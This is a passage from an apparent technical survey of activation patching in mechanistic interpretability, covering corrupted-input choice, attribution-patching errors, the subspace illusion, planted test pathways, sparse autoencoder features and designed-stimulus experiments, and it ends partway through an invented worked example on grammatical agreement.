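The effect is $(0.5+2)/(3+2) = 0.5$, so the patch restores half of the difference. The model's answer is now "are", so someone who only counted changed answers would record a complete success. An effect below 0 means the patch moves the model's output further from the right answer.

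The logit difference ignores anything that raises both answers equally. It can also detect harmful components that a probability would miss. Zhang and Nanda give an example from indirect object identification, a popular test in which the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They patched attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Earlier work had found that head 11.10 in GPT-2 small lowers the right name's score. But the right name's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so a patch could hardly lower it further. The head's effect on the probability was −0.022, short of the −0.027 cutoff for detection, but they did detect the head when they used the logit difference.

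### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The researcher can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that this direction, called noising, tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the answer, whereas patching a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer.

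Suppose component C combines the outputs of A and B and produces the answer:

| | Restore A or B alone | Break A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| C needs only one of them | Answer restored | No effect |

Patching in only one direction will miss A and B in one of these cases. When researchers disable an important attention head in a real network, other heads may act as backups and make up part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the other heads made up about 70% of it, so the disabled head appeared to have less than a third of its real effect.

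An activation can be "sufficient" to restore the answer without performing the whole computation, because a late activation contains the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring that neuron alone restores the answer, but only because its clean value already depends on both words and on the attention head's copying.

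Ablation, a simpler alternative, replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. It removes everything the activation represents, including the text's language and topic, while patching changes only what differs between the two prompts.

### Three variants

A patch normally affects every later part of the network. Path patching restricts it to one connection, for example by giving the patched value of A only to component B while everything else receives the original. This can show whether A affects the output only through B or also affects it directly, with B amplifying or partly cancelling that effect. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these two cases. Patching the direct path from A to the output changes the answer only in the second case.

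Distributed alignment search looks for a direction in activation space to patch, since a property may be spread over many neurons. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe a general version that learns a change of coordinates and then swaps some of the new coordinates between runs. With a single direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one, it replaces the activations $\mathbf{h}_t$ of the target run with

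$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h}_t + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_s-\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t)\,\mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{h}_s$ comes from the source run. Gradient descent adjusts $\mathbf{v}$ until the patched model gives the expected answer as often as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Because the search optimises for this result, success is weaker evidence than it would be for a direction chosen in advance.

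Exact activation patching needs a separate run for each component, which takes too long for millions of units. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. If patching changes an activation $\mathbf{a}$ by $\boldsymbol\delta$, and $M$ is the output score as a function of that activation, the estimated effect is $\nabla M\cdot\boldsymbol\delta$. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. The estimate assumes that $M$ changes linearly as the activation moves from its original value to its patched value.

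### Choosing the corrupted input

Patching can only reveal parts of the model whose activations differ between the two prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't reveal a component that only represents that the answer is a country, because both answers are countries. The corrupted prompt is therefore a designed stimulus, and the researcher has to know which properties it changes.

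Take the text "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", whose answer is "Mary". The following table is adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda:

| Names in the corrupted text | Its answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John, named first | Which name is the answer, and where it appears |
| Mary and John … Mary | John, named second | Which name is the answer |
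| Mary and John … John | Mary, named first | Where the answer appears |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether a name is repeated |

The first of these can't show whether an important head represents the name or its position, but the next two can.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding strong Gaussian noise to the lists of numbers that represent its key words, instead of swapping the words. This noise is meant only to destroy information, unlike the noise in reverse correlation, but it may also disturb the rest of the computation.

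Zhang and Nanda compared the two kinds of corruption, noise and swapped words, on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject (such as "Eiffel Tower"). With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with an earlier hypothesis that the model recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. With swapped words, this peak was barely visible. When they varied the number of layers patched together, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped words.

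Patching several layers together also exaggerated the peak. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. This may be because the layers work together or because a wide patch blocks more of the corrupted information.

On the test with John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda identified different sets of attention heads when they used noise than when they swapped words. With noise, one head that normally helps to detect the repeated name seemed to harm the answer. In clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the names reversed, but after noise they split their attention almost equally between the names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the full logit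 difference after a swap (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

Zhang and Nanda treat this as tentative evidence that noise pushes the model off-distribution, and recommend swapping matched words where possible. They don't claim that noise always inflates the results, and on some arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J, the swap produced the sharper peak. The results also depend on which words are changed. When they corrupted the second "John", they found at most one of the three main copying heads, but when they changed the first "John" and "Mary", nearly every variant of the method found all three.

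#### Benchmarks with fixed pairs

Results are hard to compare when studies choose different corrupted inputs, so the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark supplies a fixed counterfactual input for every example. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that used the benchmark. One track evaluated circuits, which are sets of components and connections that are supposed to perform a task. The benchmark replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the counterfactual input and measures how much of the original logit difference remains. It repeats this for nine circuit sizes and combines the results into a distance from the full model, where 0 is best.

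For GPT-2 on the names test, an attribution method scored 0.03 when it used counterfactual activations to find the circuit and 0.29 when it used average activations (lower is better). A random circuit scored 0.75. Counterfactual activations did better in all 11 combinations of model and task. However, the benchmark also uses counterfactual activations to evaluate the circuits, which favours methods that used them in the search. On a separate set of models with known circuits, average activations did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 (higher is better).

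The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats circuit discovery and causal verification as separate topics. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar distinction in their advice on prompts. They recommend narrow changes for exploration, because these help identify what each component represents, and a wide range of prompts for confirming a finished explanation.

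### Errors in attribution patching

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with exact patching in five families of language models. They describe the true effect as

$$M(\mathbf{a}+\boldsymbol\delta)-M(\mathbf{a}) = \nabla M\cdot\boldsymbol\delta + \tfrac12\,\boldsymbol\delta^{\top}H\boldsymbol\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. If $M = 2a+a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 1, the estimate is 2 but the true effect is 3. The second term supplies the missing 1.

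Zhang and Wang found that most of this curvature comes from how later layers respond to the patch. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore calculate the second term for the whole network, either in one step or in several smaller steps between the two activations. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

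| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction hardly helped on the factual prompts. Zhang and Wang corrupted those prompts with a random token and the other prompts with a matched name, so the choice of stimulus may be partly responsible. It can't be the whole explanation, because they also used random tokens in a number-comparison task where the errors were often much smaller.

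They identify unreliable estimates by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first, which gives $1/2$ in the example above. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, above the recommended cutoff of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, this cutoff flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. A researcher testing an explanation of one unit can avoid the problem by using exact patching on that unit.

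### The subspace illusion

Exact patching can also mislead, by putting the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch along a direction. Their toy network takes one number $x$, has three hidden units, and outputs $x$ again:

$$(h_1,h_2,h_3) = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2+h_3$$

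The first unit follows the input but has no connection to the output. The second can affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input on to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$ along the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The runs differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $\mathbf{v}$, so the patch adds $(2,2,0)$ to the hidden units and changes them from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$, as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores $x$. But $\mathbf{v}$ has no component along the third unit. The patch works because the difference in the disconnected first unit also changes the dormant second unit. Patching both of these units in full would set them to 5 and 0 and leave the output at 1.

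MLP layers have many disconnected directions because their output weights ignore a large part of the layers' activations. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction that seemed to represent the positions of the names, in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They confirmed with further experiments that the model uses this second direction, and they argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

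*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes both the label "illusion" and the evidence for it. To test a direction, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that the next weights map to zero, then checked whether the patch still worked. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third hidden unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right one. Its direction $(0,0,1)$ is the sum of $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching along only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

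They also point out that patches in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the expected name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the unpatched model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied mainly on the logit difference, which can shift a lot without changing the model's answer.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as the network's mechanism. The toy network can also be described as computing $x-x+x$, with two pathways that always cancel and a third that produces the output. Wu and colleagues argue that a patch that separates the cancelling pathways reveals real structure. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible for language models, because pairs of cancelling pathways would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange information. The two descriptions of the toy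 network are algebraically equivalent, but its second unit is never 2 on real inputs, so a patch that depends on that value can't show how the network normally produces its output.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Patched states differ from normal ones even when the patch uses the right unit. In the toy network, patching the third unit gives $(1,0,5)$, and no input produces that either. Grant and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid. If normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero, two of them might be $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$. Taking the first value from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, $1.41r$ from its centre.

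They also found divergence in language models with three common methods: patching along the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. In each case, the patched activations differed more from normal activations than two samples of normal activations differed from each other.

A change $\mathbf{d}$ to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ is harmless if the next weights $W$ map it to zero, because then $W(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{d})=W\mathbf{h}$. It can be harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. An unusual pathway doesn't undermine a researcher's claim if the claim is only that a direction can control the output.

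Rejecting patches that land far from normal activations may not filter out misleading ones, as the toy network shows. Its normal states all lie on the line $(x,0,x)$. The misleading state $(3,2,1)$ is at a distance of 2.45 from this line, while $(1,0,5)$, which uses the right unit, is at a distance of 2.83.

### Pathways planted on purpose

In a real model, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The tasks were subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

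Each planted unit computes

$$a = \max(0,\ \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}-b),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the input to a later MLP layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is a chosen direction, and the threshold $b$ is higher than $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit stays at zero on all these prompts but may become active after a patch. Liu and Chen could also switch the planted pathways off. If a patch had produced the expected answer and the answer then flipped back, they counted it as a success by the wrong mechanism.

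They first tested whether distance from normal activations at the patched location could identify wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each measure by the probability that it was higher for a wrong-mechanism success than for a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest normal activation and a similar measure based on the 30 nearest both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to normal activations than genuine ones, as in the toy network. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on any task.

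Liu and Chen's own test examines what happens after the patch. They record the activation range of each later MLP neuron in normal runs that end in the same answer, repeat the patched run with every such neuron held within its range, and measure how much of the logit difference disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for three of the four kinds of planted pathway. These three were easy cases because they push individual neurons outside their normal range, which the test prevents.

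The fourth kind spreads its effect over 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its normal range, so only the combination is abnormal. On the three larger models, the original test's score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A version of the test that first moves the activations towards nearby normal combinations scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but only 0.48 for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, the original test still worked for verbs (0.94) but was close to chance for pronouns (0.54).

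Distributed alignment search was good at finding the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen ran it on models with any of the three easier kinds, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. When they barred it from using the directions that represent gender in the original model, it still changed the answer in 8% to 26% of cases, mostly through planted pathways. In GPT-2, penalising abnormal activity in later layers cut the share of successes that depended on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. But when they applied the penalty and also barred the search from the original gender directions, at least 92% of the remaining pronoun successes still used the easier planted pathways.

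#### Models without planted pathways

Because planted pathways can't show how often patching goes wrong, Liu and Chen also tested unmodified models. They counted the successes in which activity outside the normal range supplied more than a typical logit difference. With standard patching methods, including unrestricted distributed alignment search, these cases made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen2.5-7B. They also ran searches in Pythia-6.9B that excluded the previously found direction and the direction along which activations vary most. None of the 2,232 successes relied on abnormal activity to this extent.

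Qwen2.5-7B was an exception when Liu and Chen restricted the search in the same way. About 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement (49 of 154) and 14% on pronouns (10 of 71) depended on the patch pushing neurons beyond their usual range, though those neurons are active in normal use. In all of these cases, the patch was at the last word of the prompt. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates because later layers may compensate when neurons are held within their range, which can make the dependence look larger than it is.

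The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against the kinds of abnormality that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80% to 94% of the three easier kinds of successes that came from the wrong mechanism, but at most 2.6% of those that used abnormal combinations. The test also covered only MLP neurons at the last word, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention heads or at other positions.

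### Suppressing sparse autoencoder features

A researcher can also turn a single feature down instead of taking its value from another run. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) do this in the vision transformers CLIP and DINOv2 in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They encode the activations of each image patch as features, change one feature, and convert the result back into activations. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, and the error alone could change the output, so they also add back whatever the reconstruction missed in the original. The net change is then a shift along the feature's direction, like the one Gu and colleagues used.

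The images that most strongly activated one CLIP feature suggested "blue feathers". Suppressing that feature in a photograph of a blue jay changed the predicted species to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In DINOv2, suppressing a "sand" feature changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the labels elsewhere almost unchanged.

These examples show that the features can affect the output sensibly, but they are a small selection, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often suppression works as expected. Suppressing other active features by the same amount would show whether the change to a nutcracker is specific to this feature. The result also fits a feature for the colour blue, not just one for blue feathers, since removing either would make a blue jay look less like a blue jay. Photographs of blue cars and brown feathers would separate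 these explanations.

A feature can also have the right direction without ever becoming active. Bal (2026) tested this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy model with known properties. The model represented 22 of them well in only eight dimensions. Bal trained one good sparse autoencoder and one deliberately poor one on the model's activations, then matched each property to the feature with the most similar direction. A match counted as a recovery if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each property by itself and set the matching feature to zero to see whether the output changed.

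The abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features in the poor autoencoder had no causal effect. The 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, but Bal identifies only one of the 17 as similar enough to count as a recovery. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 3 of 18 recovered features in the poor autoencoder and 2 of 22 in the good one were never active when their property was present. Setting them to zero therefore changed nothing, even though their directions matched almost perfectly.

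All five mismatches had the same cause. The toy model sometimes stores two properties in opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder learned a single feature for both. Since the autoencoder's features can't be negative, this one became active for only one of the properties. Setting the feature to a negative value still produced the other property in the output, so a feature that is useless for detecting a property can still be effective for steering it. Keeping the sign of the similarity would have revealed all five before any intervention.

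Bal also tried the audit on a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The true directions in GPT-2 small are unknown, so Bal estimated them from the average difference between the two sets of prompts and lowered the cutoff to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match above that cutoff, and one of the seven matching features was never active on its concept's prompts.

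## Using designed stimuli inside patching experiments

The corrupted input in a patching experiment is a designed stimulus, but most researchers vary it very little. The table compares the usual forms of patching and designed-stimulus testing with a combination of the two, in which the researcher repeats a patch across many designed inputs.

| | Designed stimuli | Patching with one kind of pair | Patching across designed stimuli |
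|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input | An internal activation | The activation, and the inputs it comes from and goes into |
| What stays fixed | The network's weights and the properties not under test | The weights and the input | The weights, and the input during each patch |
| Levels tested | Often ten or more | Two | Two or more |
| Nuisance variables crossed | Often several, such as position and size | Usually none | As many as the researcher includes |
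| Where off-distribution problems arise | In the input | Inside the network | In both places |
| Question answered | Input, and generalisation if the stimuli vary enough | Use, for that kind of pair | All three, within the range tested |

Patching with designed stimuli has the problems of both methods. Grant and colleagues showed that patched states often differ from normal ones, and this is probably more common when the patched inputs differ from each other in many ways.

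### Why a pair has only two levels

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the property under test. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), the prompts in a pair differ only in the subject pronoun and the matching verb form. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the image the same and changes whether the prompt calls for an answer from the picture or from prior knowledge.

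Suppose a component contributes $g(x)$ to the output when the property has the value $x$, and nothing else changes how the output responds to it. Taking the component's activation from an input with value $x_j$ and patching it into a run with value $x_i$ then changes the output by

$$M_{i\leftarrow j}-M_i = g(x_j)-g(x_i).$$

A pair gives one such difference. With more values, the researcher can plot $g$, which is a tuning curve for the component's effect on the output. In this invented example, the target image contains one dot, and the source image contains one or more:

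| Dots in the source image | Effect if the component separates one from many | Effect if the component follows the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |

A researcher who compared only one dot with eight would get an effect of 6 either way.

Some researchers vary the strength of the patch instead. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) mixes the two activations,

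$$\tilde{\mathbf{a}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{target}}+\epsilon\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{source}},$$

with $\epsilon$ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) adds a fixed direction to the model's state at seven strengths from 0 to 3. These experiments show how later layers respond to a growing change, but a mixture of two activations may not match any real input. If the researcher varies the input instead, every patched activation is one that the component really produces.

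### Weber's law in language models

Weber's law states that the smallest difference people can detect between two magnitudes is a constant fraction of the magnitude. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* looks for this pattern in the internal states and answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, with some further tests on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

The stimuli for the internal measurements were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each placed in five short sentences. If a model represents numbers logarithmically, its internal states for 10 and 20 should be as far apart as those for 100 and 200. In Llama's best layers, the distances between internal states had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with this prediction, and 0.51 to 0.69 with a linear one. In both main models, the logarithmic pattern fitted better than the linear one throughout the second half of the layers,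 whether the stimuli were numbers, durations or distances.

The models' answers were less uniform. The models had to choose the larger of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger number was 5% larger to 89% when it was three times as large. Its estimated threshold was a 20% difference (confidence interval 4% to 36%), which is within the human range. Qwen's was 18%, but its confidence interval reached 153%. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio, and was only 50% even when both numbers were in digits.

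Llama and Mistral also performed at chance on durations and distances, despite the logarithmic pattern in their internal representations. The questions mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", so this result doesn't show that the models can't compare these magnitudes. The plan included a single-unit version for this situation, but it was never run.

A third measurement, of precision, fell as numbers grew in 31 of Llama's 33 layers, as predicted, but did not fall reliably in Mistral or Qwen. The measure is one divided by the distance between the states for neighbouring values, so it is highest where the values are hardest to tell apart. This makes it a questionable measure of precision.

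For the intervention, a regression found the direction in each layer that best predicted the logarithm of the number. The experiment shifted the state along this direction at four strengths during 200 comparisons, and did the same with ten random directions. The original plan used numbers in digits, but the models answered 97.6% and 99.4% of those correctly, so the patch had almost no room to change anything. A follow-up with the harder verbal questions gave these results:

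| Model and layer | Effect relative to random directions | Change with strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 4.07 times | Steady |
| Llama, layer 23 | 1.22 times | None |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 2.85 times | Steady |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 2.29 times | None |

Layers 23 and 22 had the clearest logarithmic pattern, but patching had less effect there than in the earlier layers. The difference was large in Llama and small in Mistral, and no intervention was run on Qwen. Even in Llama's layer 5, patching changed the probability of an answer by only 2.8 percentage points on average. The regression had 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers to fit, so it fitted perfectly in every layer, and many other directions would have fitted equally well. The late layers may use magnitude in a way that a shift along one direction doesn't affect.

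The failed plan shows why researchers need to measure a psychometric function before patching. Patching is most informative for questions on the steep part of the curve, where a small internal change can alter the answer. The curve also lets researchers express a patch's effect as an equivalent change in the stimulus. If a patch shifts Llama's answers as much as making one number 20% larger does, they can call it a 20% patch and compare it with patches at other layers.

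### Word frequency as a nuisance variable

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model uses different mechanisms for common and rare words. In its copying task, each prompt listed five words, a target word, ten other words and then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands. The bands contained only lowercase words and had the same mix of word lengths.

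The circuit search used an algorithm that removes a connection if replacing its signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt hardly changes the output. In the corrupted prompts, random words from the same band replaced the repeated words. Running the search on five Pythia models, with five conditions and three sets of prompts per condition, produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their connections on average, depending on the model, while circuits from the same band shared only 39% to 80%. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from the search, which finds a different circuit each time, so the partial overlap is weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

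To see whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions. They added the connections found in only one condition, then measured how much accuracy rose in that condition and in the other four. The transfer efficiency is

$$\text{TE}=\frac{\text{average rise in the other conditions}}{\text{rise in the condition itself}}.$$

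A value of 1 means the added connections help equally everywhere, while a value near 0 means they help only where the search found them.

| Model | Rise in the same condition | Rise in the others | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

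Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most 0.028.

High transfer could also mean that the test can't detect separate mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with a known answer. They trained ten small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first word. In six of the models, disabling the attention heads damaged only copying, and disabling the MLP layers damaged only the memorised answers. In these models, the transfer efficiency between the two tasks was −0.056, and the circuits shared only 21% of their connections. The test can therefore detect mechanisms as separate as these, though it might miss two that overlap more.

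They also patched between bands directly, moving the internal state at the last word from a run on one band into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output changed to the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. Most of the patches were in late layers, where the state may already contain the finished answer, so this result is weaker evidence about how the model finds that answer.

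In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits were also not fully interchangeable. Whole circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but those from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, with a noun of the opposite number before the verb, gave transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%. These results suggest that word frequency hardly affects which mechanism these models use for either task. Extracting one circuit per frequency band and comparing their connections would have led to the opposite conclusion.

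### Matched images instead of noise

Early patching studies on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, corrupted the image with Gaussian noise, and some recent studies still do. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to all the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) replaced the noise with pairs of photographs whose labels differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. In BLIP and LLaVA, only the last MLP layers appeared to matter with noise, while earlier and middle layers appeared to matter with the pairs. Pairs made with an image generator gave similar results to the photographs in BLIP. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the pairs more reliable partly because other studies had found middle layers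 important. This support is only indirect, since nobody knows which layers actually matter in these models.

Two photographs with nearly the same labels can still differ in lighting, background and the animal's size. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) therefore edited a single region of each photograph, for example to turn a red object green. They checked the edits by eye and discarded about 10%. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. This ensures that there is an effect to trace, but the results may not hold for images where the edit did not change the model's answer.

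Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, come closest to a crossed design. They combined three tasks with two kinds of image and two ways of asking the question. The last token can get visual information directly from the image tokens or from the tokens of the question, which have already collected it. To find out which route Qwen3-VL-4B uses, they replaced the activations of the question's tokens with those from a run on a different image. The table shows how often the answer then matched the other image:

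| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0% | 3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Say where an object is in the image | 0% | 90% |

Drawn shapes alone would have indicated that the model locates objects by the direct route, but photographs gave the opposite result. Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs contain distracting objects, so the model may first have to find the right one. However, the paired photographs were also mirror images with the object on the left or right, while the shapes could be at the top, bottom, left or right. Testing mirrored pairs of shapes, with and without distracting objects, would separate the effects of these two differences.

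Changing the question also mattered. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the question's tokens to name objects.

The same study shows that replacing an image with noise can mislead researchers. The matched pairs show that the model doesn't normally use the indirect route. But when Salazar and colleagues replaced the whole image with noise and patched in the question's activations from a normal run, the model named every drawn shape correctly, which suggests that it does. With noise in place of the image, the direct route carried no useful information, so the model's answer depended on the indirect route.

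### Position, scale and context in text

The nuisance variables from vision have rough equivalents in sentences. Position becomes a word's place in the sequence. The closest equivalent to scale is the number of words between two related words. Context includes any other word that could produce the same response, such as a noun that differs from the subject in grammatical number.

These properties easily change together. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) tests agreement with zero, one, two or three such nouns between the subject and the verb, with 700 sentence pairs per level. Each added noun comes in a phrase like "near the trucks", so the distance between subject and verb grows too. *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer, 2023) avoided a similar problem by moving the intervening noun closer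 to the verb without changing sentence length. People and two neural networks made more mistakes when the noun was closer, and the networks' accuracy fell almost to chance.

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) combined controlled sentences with patching in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They used six sentence structures, with 300 prompts each, and set single neurons to the values they would have had if the subject's grammatical number were different. "Openly and deliberately" and "behind the cars" put the same distance between subject and verb, but only "behind the cars", which contains a noun, weakened GPT-2's preference for the correct verb. GPT-2 used two mechanisms for agreement, one of them only when the subject and verb were adjacent. XLNet, another language model, used one mechanism for all the structures.

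*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that one feature for the subject's number had a strong effect in all four sets of sentences, but that the route from the subject to the verb depended on sentence structure. A test on one structure could therefore identify the right feature but give a wrong account of how its information reaches the verb.

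### A complete test of one explanation

An example explanation is "attention head H carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb". Head H and all the results below are invented, although *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) attributes this role to a head in Pythia-1B.

Each test sentence stops just before the verb, as in "The pilot near the truck", and the score is the logit of "smile" minus the logit of "smiles". The researcher varies four properties besides the subject's number:

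| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Position of the subject | Start of the sentence, or after "According to the report," |
| Distance to the verb | Three words or six |
| Noun between subject and verb | None, singular or plural |
| Frequency of the subject | Common or rare |

The design has 24 combinations. When no noun comes between the subject and verb, adverbs such as "quietly and patiently" fill the gap. In the long sentences with a noun, the adverbs come before "near the truck" half the time and after it half the time, so the noun isn't always further from the verb. With 50 common and 50 rare subjects, there are 1,200 pairs of singular and plural sentences. The researcher runs both sentences in each pair and patches H's output at the last word in both directions, which takes 4,800 runs.

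#### Predictions made in advance

Before running anything, the researcher writes down what the explanation and its closest rivals predict for the patch:

| What differs within the pair | If H carries the subject's number | If H carries the nearest noun's number | If H carries the first noun's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's number, no other noun | Large effect | Large effect | Large effect |
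| Subject's number, "truck" in between | Large effect | None | Large effect |
| Subject's number, after "According to the report," | Large effect | None if "truck" follows, otherwise large | None |
| Only the number of "truck" | None | Large effect | None |

The simplest pairs, in the top row, can't separate the three explanations. The pairs in the bottom row need another 1,600 patched runs, since they use sentences the model has already processed.

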